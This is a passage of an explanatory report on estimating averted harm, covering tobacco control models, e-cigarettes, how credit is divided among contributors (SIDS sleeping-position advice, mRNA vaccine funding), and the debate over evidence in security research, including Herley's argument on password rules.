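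Smoking trends before 1964 offer limited guidance on how much smoking would have fallen without tobacco control. According to Islami, Nargis and colleagues (2025), in *Averted lung cancer deaths due to reductions in cigarette smoking*, smoking among American men peaked in the 1950s and then stayed fairly stable, while smoking among women peaked in the early 1960s. Between 1965 and 2022, the share who smoked fell from 51.2% to 13.2% among men and from 33.7% to 10.0% among women. One estimate that Islami and colleagues cite is that, without tobacco control, Americans in 2011 would have smoked nearly five times as many cigarettes per person as they did.

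Smoking may well have declined somewhat anyway, because researchers had linked it to lung cancer by the early 1950s and some smokers would have heard about this and quit without an official report. Whether these quitters count against the estimate depends on what "tobacco control" means. Kenneth Warner, one of Holford's co-authors, defines it in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) as all private, voluntary and public efforts to reduce the toll of smoking. Under that definition, tobacco control includes a doctor's advice to quit, so the harm avoided by a smoker who follows it counts as averted. But the counterfactual then becomes a country where no doctor gives such advice, which is much harder to imagine than one without a cigarette tax.

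A decline in smoking can also stall. The UK government's *Modelling for the smokefree generation policy* states that smoking in England could plausibly level off or even rise without further action, as it has in Australia and New York. The model therefore holds the rates of starting, quitting and relapsing at their 2023 values. Smoking still falls for some time under this assumption, because older generations took it up at higher rates and gradually die out. It then levels off.

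The published range around the 8.0 million estimate reflects some of this uncertainty, because its ends come from a lower and an upper version of the smoking history without tobacco control. But the same team chose both versions, and they lie close together. If averted deaths are proportional to the decline in smoking that tobacco control caused, the lower end of 7.4 million corresponds to other causes explaining only about 7.5% of the total decline. If a quarter of the decline would have happened anyway, the same illustrative calculation gives about 6 million averted deaths, well below the range.

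Running more models does not resolve uncertainty about smoking histories if the models all start from the same ones. Six research groups with independent models produced the estimate of 796,000 lung cancer deaths averted, but *Impact of tobacco control on lung cancer mortality in the United States* (2012) explains that they used common inputs, as the vaccine consortium's groups did.

Other limitations push the estimate down. Warner notes that it omits deaths from second-hand smoke, and suggests that including these and the deaths averted in 2013 and 2014 would bring the total to about 10 million. 2 Minute Medicine notes that the study used 1999 figures for how much smoking raises the risk of death, and that these were too low. This increase in risk can change a great deal over time. According to DCP3, a reference work on disease control, American women who smoked had about three times the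 lung cancer risk of never-smokers in the 1960s, 13 times in the 1980s and 26 times in the 2000s. Female smokers who were 60 in the 2000s had typically smoked since early adulthood, unlike those who were 60 in the 1960s.

Other modellers have credited tobacco control with much less. Van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012), in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, simulated 20 causes of death, so that a person who escapes lung cancer may still die of something else. They attribute 9% of the gain in men's life expectancy since 1960 to tobacco control, and 14% of the gain in women's. Holford's team attributes 30% and 29% of the gains since 1964 to it. Part of the gap may be definitional, since Holford's shares apply to people aged 40, and life expectancy from birth also rises when fewer infants die. The gap still seems too large for the range of 7.4 to 8.3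 million to capture all the uncertainty.

### Adding up the effects of policies

SimSmoke, a simulation model developed by David Levy and colleagues, builds its estimate of averted deaths from the effects of individual policies. According to Levy (2016), the US version starts with the numbers of current, former and never smokers by age and sex in 1965. It updates them each year for births, deaths, and people who start smoking, quit or relapse. When a policy begins, the modellers adjust smoking rates by the effect they expect it to have. They then run the model again with policies frozen at their 1965 level, and subtract the deaths in the first run from those in the second.

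SimSmoke's estimate is about 2 million deaths averted between 1965 and 2014, a quarter of Holford's figure. The two teams overlap heavily (Levy, Holford and Rafael Meza worked on both estimates), but they were answering different questions. SimSmoke's counterfactual removes only the policies that followed the Surgeon General's report, so smokers can still learn that cigarettes kill. The 6 million difference between the estimates can't be treated as the effect of information alone, because the models differ in other ways too.

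SimSmoke's estimates depend on the size of the effect assigned to each policy. The National Academies report that the model's developers derived these effects from literature reviews and expert judgment. For prices they use elasticities, which give the percentage change in smoking for each 1% change in price. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* sets these at −0.4 for ages 10 to 17 and −0.1 for ages 35 to 64, so in the model a 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% in the younger group and 1% in the older group.

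The evidence for taxes is relatively good because American states set their own rates, so researchers can compare a state that raises its tax with neighbours that don't. In June 2024 the state tax on a pack ranged from $0.17 in Missouri to $5.35 in New York. The effect of the Fairness Doctrine is much harder to estimate. This broadcasting rule required American stations that carried cigarette advertisements in the late 1960s to carry anti-smoking messages too, and it applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. SimSmoke's developers estimate that it had cut smoking by about 24% by 2014, as much as all price increases together. They also credit it with 10.4 million of the 20.1 million deaths they estimate all policies will avert by 2065, so about half of the estimated long-run benefit depends on a few years of broadcasts whose effect researchers cannot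 isolate.

SimSmoke reproduces survey figures on American smoking from 1965 to 2012 fairly well. This is a useful check on the model, but the surveys can't show how much people would have smoked without the policies. A model that assumed weaker policy effects and a stronger underlying decline could match the same surveys and give a much smaller estimate of the harm averted. Policies may also strengthen or duplicate one another's effects, and a systematic review, *Computational Models Used to Assess US Tobacco*, calls for more work on these interactions and on validation.

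The error ranges have a similar gap. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* estimates that policies since 1989 reduced smoking in 2010 by 46%, with bounds of 28% and 66%. These bounds cover only the policy effects. The paper gives no bounds for the counterfactual, in which smoking falls from 35.4% to 31.0% without new policies.

### Lung cancer deaths up to 2022

Islami and colleagues avoid reconstructing smoking histories. About 85% of American lung cancer deaths come from smoking, so they work directly from death certificates.

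For each group by age, sex and race, the researchers estimate what the lung cancer death rate would have been without tobacco control. Where the rate was already falling in 1970, they hold it at the 1970 level. Where it rose steeply and began falling immediately after its peak, they hold it at the peak. In the remaining groups, the rise slowed before the rate fell. They take this slowing as an early sign of people smoking less, so they project the rate forward using the trend from its steepest years. For men, the projected rise stops in the year the actual rate peaked. For women, it can continue until it reaches the men's expected rate, or until 2022. Multiplying each expected rate by the population and subtracting the recorded deaths gives 3.86 million lung cancer deaths averted between 1970 and 2022, and 76 million life-years gained.

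The main estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.84 to 3.87 million, less than half a percent either way. Holding every group at its observed peak, instead of extending any trend lines, lowers the estimate by 44%, to 2.17 million. For men it falls by a quarter, from 2.25 to 1.70 million. For women it falls by 71%, from 1.61 million to 472,000, because the main estimate assumes that women would have gone on smoking more until they resembled men. That assumption is plausible, given how far behind men they started, but it is a guess about social history, and the confidence interval does not account for the chance that it is wrong.

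The method could also credit tobacco control with deaths that better treatment or earlier detection averted. Islami and colleagues did not model either, but they cite an estimate that treatment averted only about 60,000 lung cancer deaths up to 2020, less than 2% of their total. Screening reached few eligible people before 2022. Treatment therefore affects the total far less than the choice of expected rate does.

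| Estimate | Deaths covered | Counterfactual | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holford's team | All causes, 1964–2012 | No tobacco control of any kind | 8.0 million |
| SimSmoke | All causes, 1965–2014 | Policies stay as in 1965 | 2 million |
| Islami and colleagues, main estimate | Lung cancer, 1970–2022 | Some death rates rise further | 3.9 million |
| Islami and colleagues, stricter estimate | Lung cancer, 1970–2022 | Death rates stay at their peak | 2.2 million |

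### E-cigarettes and the moving baseline

E-cigarettes have made the counterfactual harder to define because they give smokers another way to quit and might have spread even without tobacco control. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so e-cigarettes can have had little effect on the totals so far, but they matter much more for projections. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates that American policies between 1993 and 2017 averted about 436,000 deaths by 2017 and will have averted 7.5 million by 2067, so 94% of the estimated benefit comes after 2017. If many of those smokers would have switched to vaping anyway, the policies will avert fewer deaths than the model estimates.

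One way to measure the effect of vaping on smoking is to extend the earlier smoking trend. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* checked its model against the years 1993 to 2012, before vaping became widespread, then compared actual smoking up to 2018 with a projection that assumed e-cigarettes did not exist. *Scoping of Policy Impacts for Regulating E-cigarettes (SPIRE)*, a review of the modelling, describes a British application of this approach, which suggested that vaping helped to reduce smoking between 2012 and 2019. However, the difference between projected and actual smoking also includes the effects of any other changes after 2012 that the model omits.

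More direct evidence is mixed. *Harm Reduction Implications of Vaping Overtaking Smoking in Great Britain* finds the continued fall in smoking consistent with vapers quitting cigarettes, but notes that cross-sectional data cannot establish the cause. The studies in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, a systematic review, reach different conclusions about whether vaping leads young people to smoke. If vaping leads some teenagers who would never have smoked to take up cigarettes, it adds to the harm from smoking.

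A simple before-and-after comparison can credit a policy with a decline that was already under way. A long record from before the policy at least guards against this mistake. For example, cigarette smoking was lower after South Korea's government warned about e-cigarettes in October 2019. But *Differential impact of South Korea’s 2019 E-cigarette advisory* shows that smoking had been falling by about half a percentage point a year since 2007, and it found no clear change in level or trend after the warning.

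Tobacco control in England now includes vaping, through the national Swap to Stop programme, which gives smokers free vapes. *Associations between the national ‘Swap to Stop’ programme offering free vapes* links the programme's introduction to a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the share of quit attempts that used them. This is a proxy measure, since many attempts fail. Because some of these smokers would have bought a vape themselves, an evaluator can't put vaping wholly in the counterfactual or wholly in the programme. Only the smokers who would not have bought one belong in the averted burden.

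## Crediting averted harm to the research behind it

Childhood vaccination averted an estimated 154 million deaths, and Holford's team estimates that American tobacco control averted 8.0 million. Both figures are for whole programmes, which began with research but also depended on money, legislation and delivery. The researchers relied on other people's earlier findings, and if they had failed, someone else might have made the same discovery a few years later.

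### Three rules for dividing the credit

Suppose a laboratory develops a vaccine, a manufacturer produces it and a health service gives it to children. The vaccine averts 10,000 deaths a year for 20 years, or 200,000 in all. If any one of the three had not contributed, the vaccine would have averted no deaths.

The simplest rule is *full credit*, which gives every necessary contributor credit for the whole averted burden. Under this rule, the laboratory, the manufacturer and the health service are each credited with averting 200,000 deaths, which adds up to 600,000, three times the real total. Each claim is correct on its own, since 200,000 more people would have died if any one contributor had been missing. But the claims can't be added together, because they all count the same deaths.

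Giving each contributor full credit can also lead people to choose the worse project. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines 20 people who can either join one project worth 100 units, which fails if anyone is missing, or run separate projects worth 10 units each. Under full credit, each person would claim 100 units for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one, even though the separate projects are worth 200 units in total.

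*Equal shares* keep the total at 100%. The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, gives equal shares when every contributor is necessary. To calculate it, an evaluator imagines the contributors joining one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how many averted deaths each one adds. A contributor's credit is its average over all the orders. Three contributors can join in six orders. They avert no deaths until the last one joins, so the last one gets all the credit in that order. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the total, or about 66,700 deaths.

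Sempere prefers Shapley values because they always add up to the total and don't depend on who came first, but they change with how the evaluator groups the contributors. In another of his invented examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that sends reminders adds another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the additional vaccinations, or 250,000. If the evaluator divides the government into ten agencies, each of them necessary, the charity gets credit for an eleventh, or about 45,000.

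Discoveries raise a further difficulty, because researchers often have rivals. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so the world would still have had it if either man had been missing. An evaluator who removes them one at a time therefore gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value gives them half each. Neither answer helps much in deciding whether to fund a mathematician, because that decision depends on how much later the discovery would have come without that mathematician's work.

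*Time-advance credit* counts only the harm averted because a result came sooner. If the vaccine prevents 10,000 deaths a year and a rival would have developed it two years later, the laboratory is credited with averting 20,000 deaths, whether the programme lasts 20 years or 50. A slow rollout doesn't change this if the rival's rollout would have been equally slow.

The laboratory still needed the manufacturer and the health service to avert those 20,000 deaths. If the evaluator recalculates the Shapley value assuming the rival would have stepped in, the laboratory gets credit for a third of them, or about 6,700. The same laboratory therefore gets credit for averting 200,000, 66,700, 20,000 or 6,700 deaths, depending on the rule.

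For a funding decision, time-advance credit is usually the most useful, because it estimates what the money changed. Equal shares are better when several contributors want to report the same averted harm without double-counting it. Time-advance credit has the drawback of depending on an estimate of how much longer the rival would have needed. If the rival would have needed ten years rather than two, the laboratory's credit rises from 20,000 averted deaths to 100,000.

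### Infant sleeping position: a delay that happened

Estimating the length of the wait usually means guessing about events that never took place, but researchers could study a real delay in the case of infant sleeping position.

Sleeping on the front is a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexpected death of a baby for which doctors can find no other explanation. For decades, many childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep in this position. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* but the front in the 1956 edition, and later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit.

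Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, investigated when the evidence had become strong enough to show that a baby's sleeping position could be dangerous. They collected 40 studies, nearly all of which compared babies who had died with healthy ones. They then used cumulative meta-analysis, adding the studies in order of publication and recalculating the combined result after each one.

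The only two studies available by 1970 gave a combined odds ratio of 2.93 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping, which for a rare event means nearly three times the risk. The 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 7.47, excluded 1 (no difference) but left the size of the effect very uncertain. No further study appeared until 1986, although several investigators had collected data in the meantime.

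Gilbert and colleagues then made what they call a "crude estimate" of the deaths caused by the harmful advice. They assumed that without it, 0.6 babies per 1,000 in England and Wales would have died of SIDS after the first month of life, as in the year after the government's "Back to Sleep" campaign of November 1991. Between 1974 and 1991, there were 11,000 more deaths than expected at that rate, or nearly 12 a week. They conclude that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia.

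The date of 1970 is open to challenge. One of the two early studies had its breakdown into front, back and side sleeping published in 1972, as a histogram, and Gilbert and colleagues later got the exact figures from the researcher. A reviewer in 1970 would probably have had to write to him for them. When Gilbert and colleagues compared the front with all other positions combined, the result became statistically significant only in 1986, with five studies. If the evidence was sufficient only then, the avoidable delay was about five years. At an average of roughly 600 excess deaths a year, an illustrative calculation gives about 3,000 deaths in England and Wales, rather than 11,000.

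The estimate also assumes that parents would have changed their habits by 1974, and that the advice caused the entire excess. SIDS had begun to fall in some countries before the national campaigns, according to AAFP's *Clinical Evidence Handbook*, a reference for family doctors. But Gilbert and colleagues point out that SIDS fell by 50–70% in numerous countries as front sleeping declined, which is hard to explain if sleeping position mattered little.

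Nobody did the review, but even if it had averted only 3,000 deaths, the benefit would have been very large for the work involved. The work was to find and combine existing studies, which required no new patients or laboratories. The review's time-advance credit would also have been large, because nobody else was about to do it. If doctors in 1970 had found the evidence too weak to act on, the review could still have prompted other investigators to publish their data sooner.

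Combining studies was especially valuable here because the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts made the danger harder to see. Low-risk families were more likely to follow it, so front sleeping looked safer while doctors were recommending it. The combined odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones.

### The Surgeon General's report and mRNA vaccines

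The Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking assembled evidence from studies already in print. Vivarium Research's *Population Attributable Fractions* describes a calculation the epidemiologist Richard Doll had made more than a decade earlier. He counted 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales and estimated that there would have been 1,875 if nobody had smoked, which attributes 83% of the deaths to smoking.

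The 1964 report may not deserve credit for all 8.0 million averted deaths that Holford's team counts from that year, because other experts could have assembled the same studies. If another respected body would have published an equally persuasive report in 1969, the 1964 report deserves credit only for the deaths averted by publishing five years earlier. The researchers who did the original studies deserve separate credit, because neither report could have been written without their work.

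The development of mRNA vaccines in 2020 depended on decades of earlier research, which a review of existing papers could not have replaced. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein, and scientists first had to solve several problems, such as how to deliver the instructions into cells intact.

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, estimated what the US government had paid for this work. They started from the patents behind the vaccines, identified 205 researchers, and searched for their government grants related to any of four key inventions. They added spending by the Department of Defense and by the agency that funds medical countermeasures. The total was $337 million before 2020 and $31.9 billion by March 2022. Buying doses accounted for 92% of the $31.9 billion, and research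 before the pandemic for about 1%.

The $337 million is a minimum, as Lalani and colleagues acknowledge. It excludes $5.9 billion in grants that they classed as indirectly related, more than 17 times as much. It also excludes spending by companies, foundations and other governments, including Canada's, which paid for much of the work on the fatty particles that carry the mRNA. Their main database begins in 1985, but *How Did We Get Here*, a review of vaccine hesitancy, traces the research back to the discovery of mRNA in Paris in 1961. If credit is divided equally, each additional predecessor reduces the share that the others receive.

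Time-advance credit requires an estimate of how much later vaccines would have arrived without the research, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide where the research began. Okuyama (2022) provides a little evidence in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, which compares BioNTech and Moderna, which had years of mRNA research and clinical trials behind them, with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. He concluded that the earlier work and government support had helped the two companies move fast. One comparison can't show how many months the research saved. Also, other types of COVID-19 vaccine came into use during the first year, so without the research there would have been fewer or later vaccines, rather than none. But each month matters far more at the height of an epidemic than in a routine programme, so even a short advance could have averted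 many deaths.

### Prevention, screening and treatment

*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) divides averted deaths by type of intervention. It estimates that Americans avoided 5.94 million deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer. Prevention and screening account for 4.75 million of these, or 80%, and better treatment accounts for the rest. The paper's breakdown by cancer attributes 3.39 million averted deaths to tobacco control alone. The text gives 3.45 million for tobacco control, but in the breakdown that is the total for lung cancer, which includes deaths averted by treatment.

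How much credit each measure gets depends partly on which one the evaluator counts first, because more than one measure can prevent the same death. Goddard and colleagues credit treatment with the deaths it would have averted by itself, and prevention and screening with any further deaths they avert. Suppose 1,000 people would die of a cancer, screening cuts deaths by 40%, and treatment cuts the remaining deaths by 20%. Together they avert 520 deaths. If the evaluator counts treatment first, treatment gets credit for 200 of these and screening for 320. If screening comes first, it gets credit for 400 and treatment for 120.

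One solution is to average over all the orders, as with the Shapley value, which here gives 360 deaths to screening and 160 to treatment. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) applies this averaging to the risk factors for heart disease. Averaging probably wouldn't change the 80% much, because tobacco control accounts for most of the total and treatment did little to reduce lung cancer deaths.

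Goddard and colleagues describe the preventive measures as "interventions discovered through research", but they estimate the benefit of using those interventions by modeling a world without them. They don't model a world in which any of the research failed or came later. Tobacco control accounts for 57% of all the averted deaths, and researchers had published the main evidence against smoking well before 1975, so much of the benefit came from applying old findings. A funder therefore can't infer from the 80% that prevention research deserves most of next year's budget.

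### Signs of a faulty claim

A US agency could divide the $337 million spent on mRNA vaccine research before the pandemic by the 19.8 million deaths that Watson and colleagues estimate COVID-19 vaccines averted in their first year, and announce that its research had saved lives for $17 each. This claim is invented, but its faults are typical. The most obvious is that the 19.8 million includes deaths averted by every type of COVID-19 vaccine, not just mRNA vaccines. Correcting that would leave several other faults.

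The agency does not say when someone else would have developed the vaccines without its money. In effect, it assumes that nobody ever would have, and so it takes credit for all the harm the vaccines averted, even though its funding may only have brought them forward by months or years.

The Canadian government, the vaccine companies and the agencies that bought the doses could all claim credit for preventing the same deaths. If their claims add up to more than the programme's total, some deaths have been counted more than once. Claims by different disciplines can also overlap. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021) estimate in *Progress in cancer epidemiology* that the European Union avoided 4.96 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021, and name progress in epidemiology and prevention as a key cause. But their total includes 102,000 avoided leukaemia deaths, which oncologists could reasonably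 credit to better treatment.

The invented claim also leaves out most of the research that failed. Lalani and colleagues traced grants back from successful inventions, which is a sensible way to estimate what those inventions cost, but a funder in 1990 couldn't have known which grants would succeed. Some of the failures were also useful. Work on the coronavirus spike protein drew on decades of research into why a vaccine against another respiratory virus had failed in 1966. Lalani and colleagues also cite a study of HIV vaccine research, which cost $15 billion and met repeated setbacks but helped lay the groundwork for COVID-19 vaccines. Adding that $15 billion alone would raise the agency's cost per averted death from $17 to about $775.

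## The dispute over what counts as evidence in security research

Trials have to show that a vaccine works before anyone can divide the credit for it, but cybersecurity researchers disagree about what could show that a defence works or doesn't. The dispute matters to funders because people who can't tell that a measure is useless will keep paying for it.

### The call for a science of security

Paul van Oorschot's *Science of Security* (2018) traces the movement of that name to work that the US National Security Agency (NSA) sponsored in 2008. Two years later, the Department of Defense consulted JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The department complained that it was hard to tell whether a change to its systems had made them more or less secure, let alone by how much.

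JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) found that security researchers mainly lacked a common language with precise definitions and shared protocols for experiments that others could repeat. JASON did not expect to find laws like those of physics, because people built the whole environment and attackers change their methods in response to defences. It also doubted that anyone could definitively measure how secure a system is. A metric can record which known attacks a system resists, but not whether it would resist attacks nobody has seen yet.

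JASON recommended research centres that would connect universities, industry and government. The NSA backs a network of university centres, which it calls lablets. SoS-VO's *Science of Security and Privacy Annual Report 2017* (2017) covers research at the Universities of Illinois and Maryland, among others. The NSA's view of what the field lacked was more theoretical than JASON's. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) quotes the NSA's definition of security science as a body of "laws, axioms and provable theories" that should apply across particular systems and attacks.

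The NSA also awards an annual prize for the best scientific paper on security. Dan Geer, one of the judges, wrote that their views on what to look for vary "rather a lot". Some put reproducible methods first, some hope for a unifying theory, and others want a hypothesis followed by a designed experiment. Van Oorschot's slides describe the National Academies' 2017 report on foundational cybersecurity research as a "high-level roadmap" of goals and directions for the science.

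According to Spring and colleagues, a British institute founded in 2012 collects evidence on how much risk a security method removes and what the method costs, including lost productivity. An evaluator of prevention research needs the same two figures.

### Why required measures accumulate

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thinks the trouble lies in the kind of claim that security experts make. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues roughly as follows:

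1. To call a system secure is to say that it will avoid bad outcomes, including in the future.
2. A breach shows that a system was not secure.
3. No observation shows that a system is secure, because a breach may still be to come.
4. To refute the claim "you must do X to be secure", someone would have to find a secure system that doesn't do X.
5. By step 3, nobody can ever identify such a system, so no observation can refute the claim.

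The list of required measures can therefore only grow. A newly discovered attack is a reason to add a measure, but no observation is a reason to remove one.

Claims that a security measure is sufficient are much easier to test than claims that it is necessary. If an expert says that X is enough to keep a system secure, a single breach of a system that does X refutes the claim. Security experts therefore find out when they have too little protection, but not when they have too much.

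### Testing one password rule

One rule is that a password must have at least eight characters, including letters, digits and special characters, to be secure. Herley reports that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience doesn't refute the rule, because someone could still guess the password. A break-in to an account whose password follows the rule doesn't refute it either, because the rule gives a necessary condition for security, not a sufficient one, and the likely response is to add another rule.

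A defender of the rule might turn to arithmetic. There are about 309 million possible passwords of six lowercase letters, and about 6.6 quadrillion of eight characters from a standard keyboard. At JASON's figure of 32 million guesses a second on one processor core, trying them all would take about ten seconds for the short passwords and more than six years for the long ones. But whether the difference protects anyone depends on the attacker, as this illustrative comparison of two randomly chosen passwords shows:

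| What the attacker can do | Six lowercase letters | Eight mixed characters |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten guesses on the login page before it locks | Almost certainly safe | Almost certainly safe |
| Steal the site's file of scrambled passwords and test guesses on one core for a day | Guessed | Almost certainly safe |
| Steal the file and use 9,000 cores overnight | Guessed | Guessed |
| Record the user's keystrokes | Stolen | Stolen |

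The longer password helps only against the attacker in the second row. The rule's defender can say that such an attacker will eventually come, but no observation can refute that claim either unless it includes a deadline.

The arithmetic also holds only if people choose their characters at random. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended mixed characters in 1979 because users were choosing English words. Digits and symbols were expected to push users towards random-looking strings. For three decades few researchers checked whether this happened, partly because sites stored passwords only in scrambled form. Later studies found that the rules did not have this effect. In June 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US government standards, revised its guidance to discourage complex composition rules and regular forced password changes.

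### Claims that a measure improves security

An expert can make the more modest claim that a measure improves security. If researchers compare people who use the measure with people who don't and find that the users suffer less harm, that supports the claim. But Herley points out that if the two groups do equally well, the measure's supporters can still explain the result away. They can say that the measure is a backup that helps only when the main defence fails, that attackers may have switched to an easier route, or that the attack may be too rare for the study to detect any benefit.

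Researchers are often right that attacks are too rare to show whether a defense works. Suppose that an attack hits one user in a million each year, and that researchers compare a million protected users with a million unprotected ones. In about 37% of years, the unprotected group will have no victims purely by chance, so the comparison will show no benefit even if the defense works perfectly.

Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim has failed. The conditions have to be specific. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can always say that the attackers in the study weren't motivated enough.

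Without such tests, experts also have no good way to rank measures. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely on which advice mattered most. Following all of the advice may be impossible. For example, using a different password for every account is good protection against a breach at one site spreading to others, but someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

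### What a proof leaves out

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems with mathematics. A cryptographer can prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem believed to be extremely hard. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot replied, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, that such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the system and its attackers. Only observation can show whether the real system matches the model.

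SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, shows that a mathematically correct security proof can miss practical attacks. Cryptographers had proved a variant of SSH secure, but their model left out the information attackers could get from the different ways real software reports errors. Attackers could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch how the receiving computer responded, and gradually recover some of the original message.

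Proofs also depend on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. A cryptographer's assumption that attackers *cannot* solve some problem is proved wrong if one of them solves it. But if the cryptographer assumes that attackers *can* steal the password file, no observation will show that they can't. A proof that a defence is necessary has to assume that attackers can do something, so it can't justify the password rule.

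Herley and van Oorschot still think proofs are valuable, because a proof narrows the list of things that could go wrong. For example, the security of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public network, depends on a few well-understood assumptions. After reports that the NSA had compromised it, researchers used those assumptions to work out where the weakness probably lay.

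In their review of the wider field, they found that security researchers often leave assumptions unstated, trust models that nobody has checked against data, and collect evidence that confirms what they already believe. They could not readily identify any way in which work labeled "science of security" was better. They recommend that researchers separate what they have proved from what they have observed, state their assumptions, and design studies that could show a belief to be false. They also want advice to rest on evidence rather than the authority of whoever issued it, and warn against treating physics or cryptography as the model for the whole field.

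### The reply from philosophy of science

Spring and colleagues agree with many of these recommendations but reject the diagnosis. They think Herley and van Oorschot rely on an outdated philosophy of science, in which scientists state general laws and try to refute them. Biologists and sociologists mostly explain things by mechanisms, the parts and activities that together produce an effect, and few of their useful statements are universal laws that one observation could overturn. Spring and colleagues think security is already a science, and that the better question is why its results are often unsatisfactory.

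They also argue that a science doesn't need controlled experiments, since meteorologists can't set off hurricanes but can observe them systematically. Research on passwords combines several kinds of evidence. Researchers have interviewed people about how they think about security, and analysed hundreds of thousands of leaked passwords to see how often people reuse them. One team tested a meter that shows users how strong a new password is. People chose better passwords with it in the laboratory, but it had no discernible effect in a field study of low-value accounts.

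Spring and colleagues argue that reproducibility, which JASON had found lacking, comes in several forms. Someone who writes a rule for detecting intrusions can rerun it on the same recorded network traffic, rewrite it for different software, or try it on another network. A researcher who can't share private data may still be able to repeat the study with new participants.

Many security researchers now publish *artifacts*, the code and data behind a paper, and conference reviewers check whether they work. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites evidence that this checking makes successful reproduction more likely, although artifacts that pass don't always prove usable or have the hoped-for long-term impact. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) examines whether language models could help with the checking.

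*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats sharing data, sharing code and preregistering an analysis as separate commitments, so a company that can't release its network records may still be able to do the other two. The review also describes a hazard peculiar to this field, which is that shared artifacts may contain insecure code. Rani and Rossow examined 509 artifacts from leading security venues and judged that about 42% of the most common problems they found could be a security concern in practical use. The usual checks establish whether an artifact works, but not whether it is safe for others to run.

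### Which replies answer Herley

Much of the reply from Spring and colleagues answers a different question from the one Herley raised in 2016. They show that security researchers gather real evidence, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field can't be scientific. But Herley's argument is about a type of claim, and it would hold even if every security researcher had excellent methods. It also doesn't depend on an outdated definition of science. Herley says people can see the practical drawback, that mistaken requirements never get corrected, without taking a side in that debate.

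Better reproducibility doesn't resolve his objection either, because other researchers could repeat the password arithmetic perfectly without showing that the attacker in the second row exists.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works well for claims that a defence is sufficient, because any successful attack is a counterexample. Claims that a defence is necessary still face Herley's problem, because a counterexample would have to be a system known to be secure without that defence.

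The point about mechanisms comes closer to answering Herley. Forced password changes are supposed to lock out someone who has learned the old password. In 2010 Zhang, Monrose and Reiter found that many people's new passwords were easy to guess from their old ones. They didn't need to find a perfectly secure system to learn this, and their finding removed much of the reason for the rule. Spring and colleagues note that governments now draw on research of this kind for their password advice. Observations can't refute the claim that a measure is necessary, but they can undermine the case for believing it. Herley is therefore wrong if he means that observations can never give people a good reason to drop a measure.

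Herley could fairly reply that this supports his remedy, since the researchers tested a specific claim about what people do when a site makes them change their passwords. The history also supports his worry about accumulation. NIST reversed Morris and Thompson's recommendation 38 years after they made it, and users bore the burden throughout.

His argument is weakest against numerical claims of improvement. Suppose researchers follow two groups of ten million similar users, and attackers break into 1,000 accounts in the group without a security measure and 990 in the group with it. The measure might still help a little, but an expert who claimed it would halve break-ins among users like these was almost certainly wrong. A funder can act on that without knowing whether anyone is "secure".

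### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a security proposal doesn't need to decide whether the field is a science. Three questions cover most of what the dispute has to offer in practice:

1. Which attacker does the work assume? The answer should say what the attacker can and can't do, and what evidence there is that such attackers exist.
2. What result would count against the claim? The applicant should name it before collecting the data, together with the size of benefit that the study could detect.
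3. What would people stop doing if the claim failed? If the answer is nothing, the study is unlikely to save anyone money or effort, whatever it finds.

Forced password changes are meant to keep out an attacker who has learned an old password and wants to get back in. If the attacker can usually guess the new password, the claim that these changes protect accounts fails, and organisations would then stop requiring them every 90 days.

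The questions also help in judging papers that demonstrate a new attack. Herley and van Oorschot observe that breaking into a system teaches little if everyone already thought it insecure. An attack is more informative when it overturns a belief that defenders relied on. For example, many experts assumed that a computer was safe from malicious programs if attackers couldn't insert code. Researchers then showed that attackers could do the same damage by stringing together pieces of the legitimate code already on the machine, so defenders had to rethink what blocking inserted code could achieve.

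Getting researchers to answer such questions may be difficult. The organisers of one security workshop spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses, with almost no success, because enforcing the requirement would have left the workshop with no papers. A funder has more leverage because it can ask for the answers before paying for the work.

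## Measuring whether security measures reduce losses

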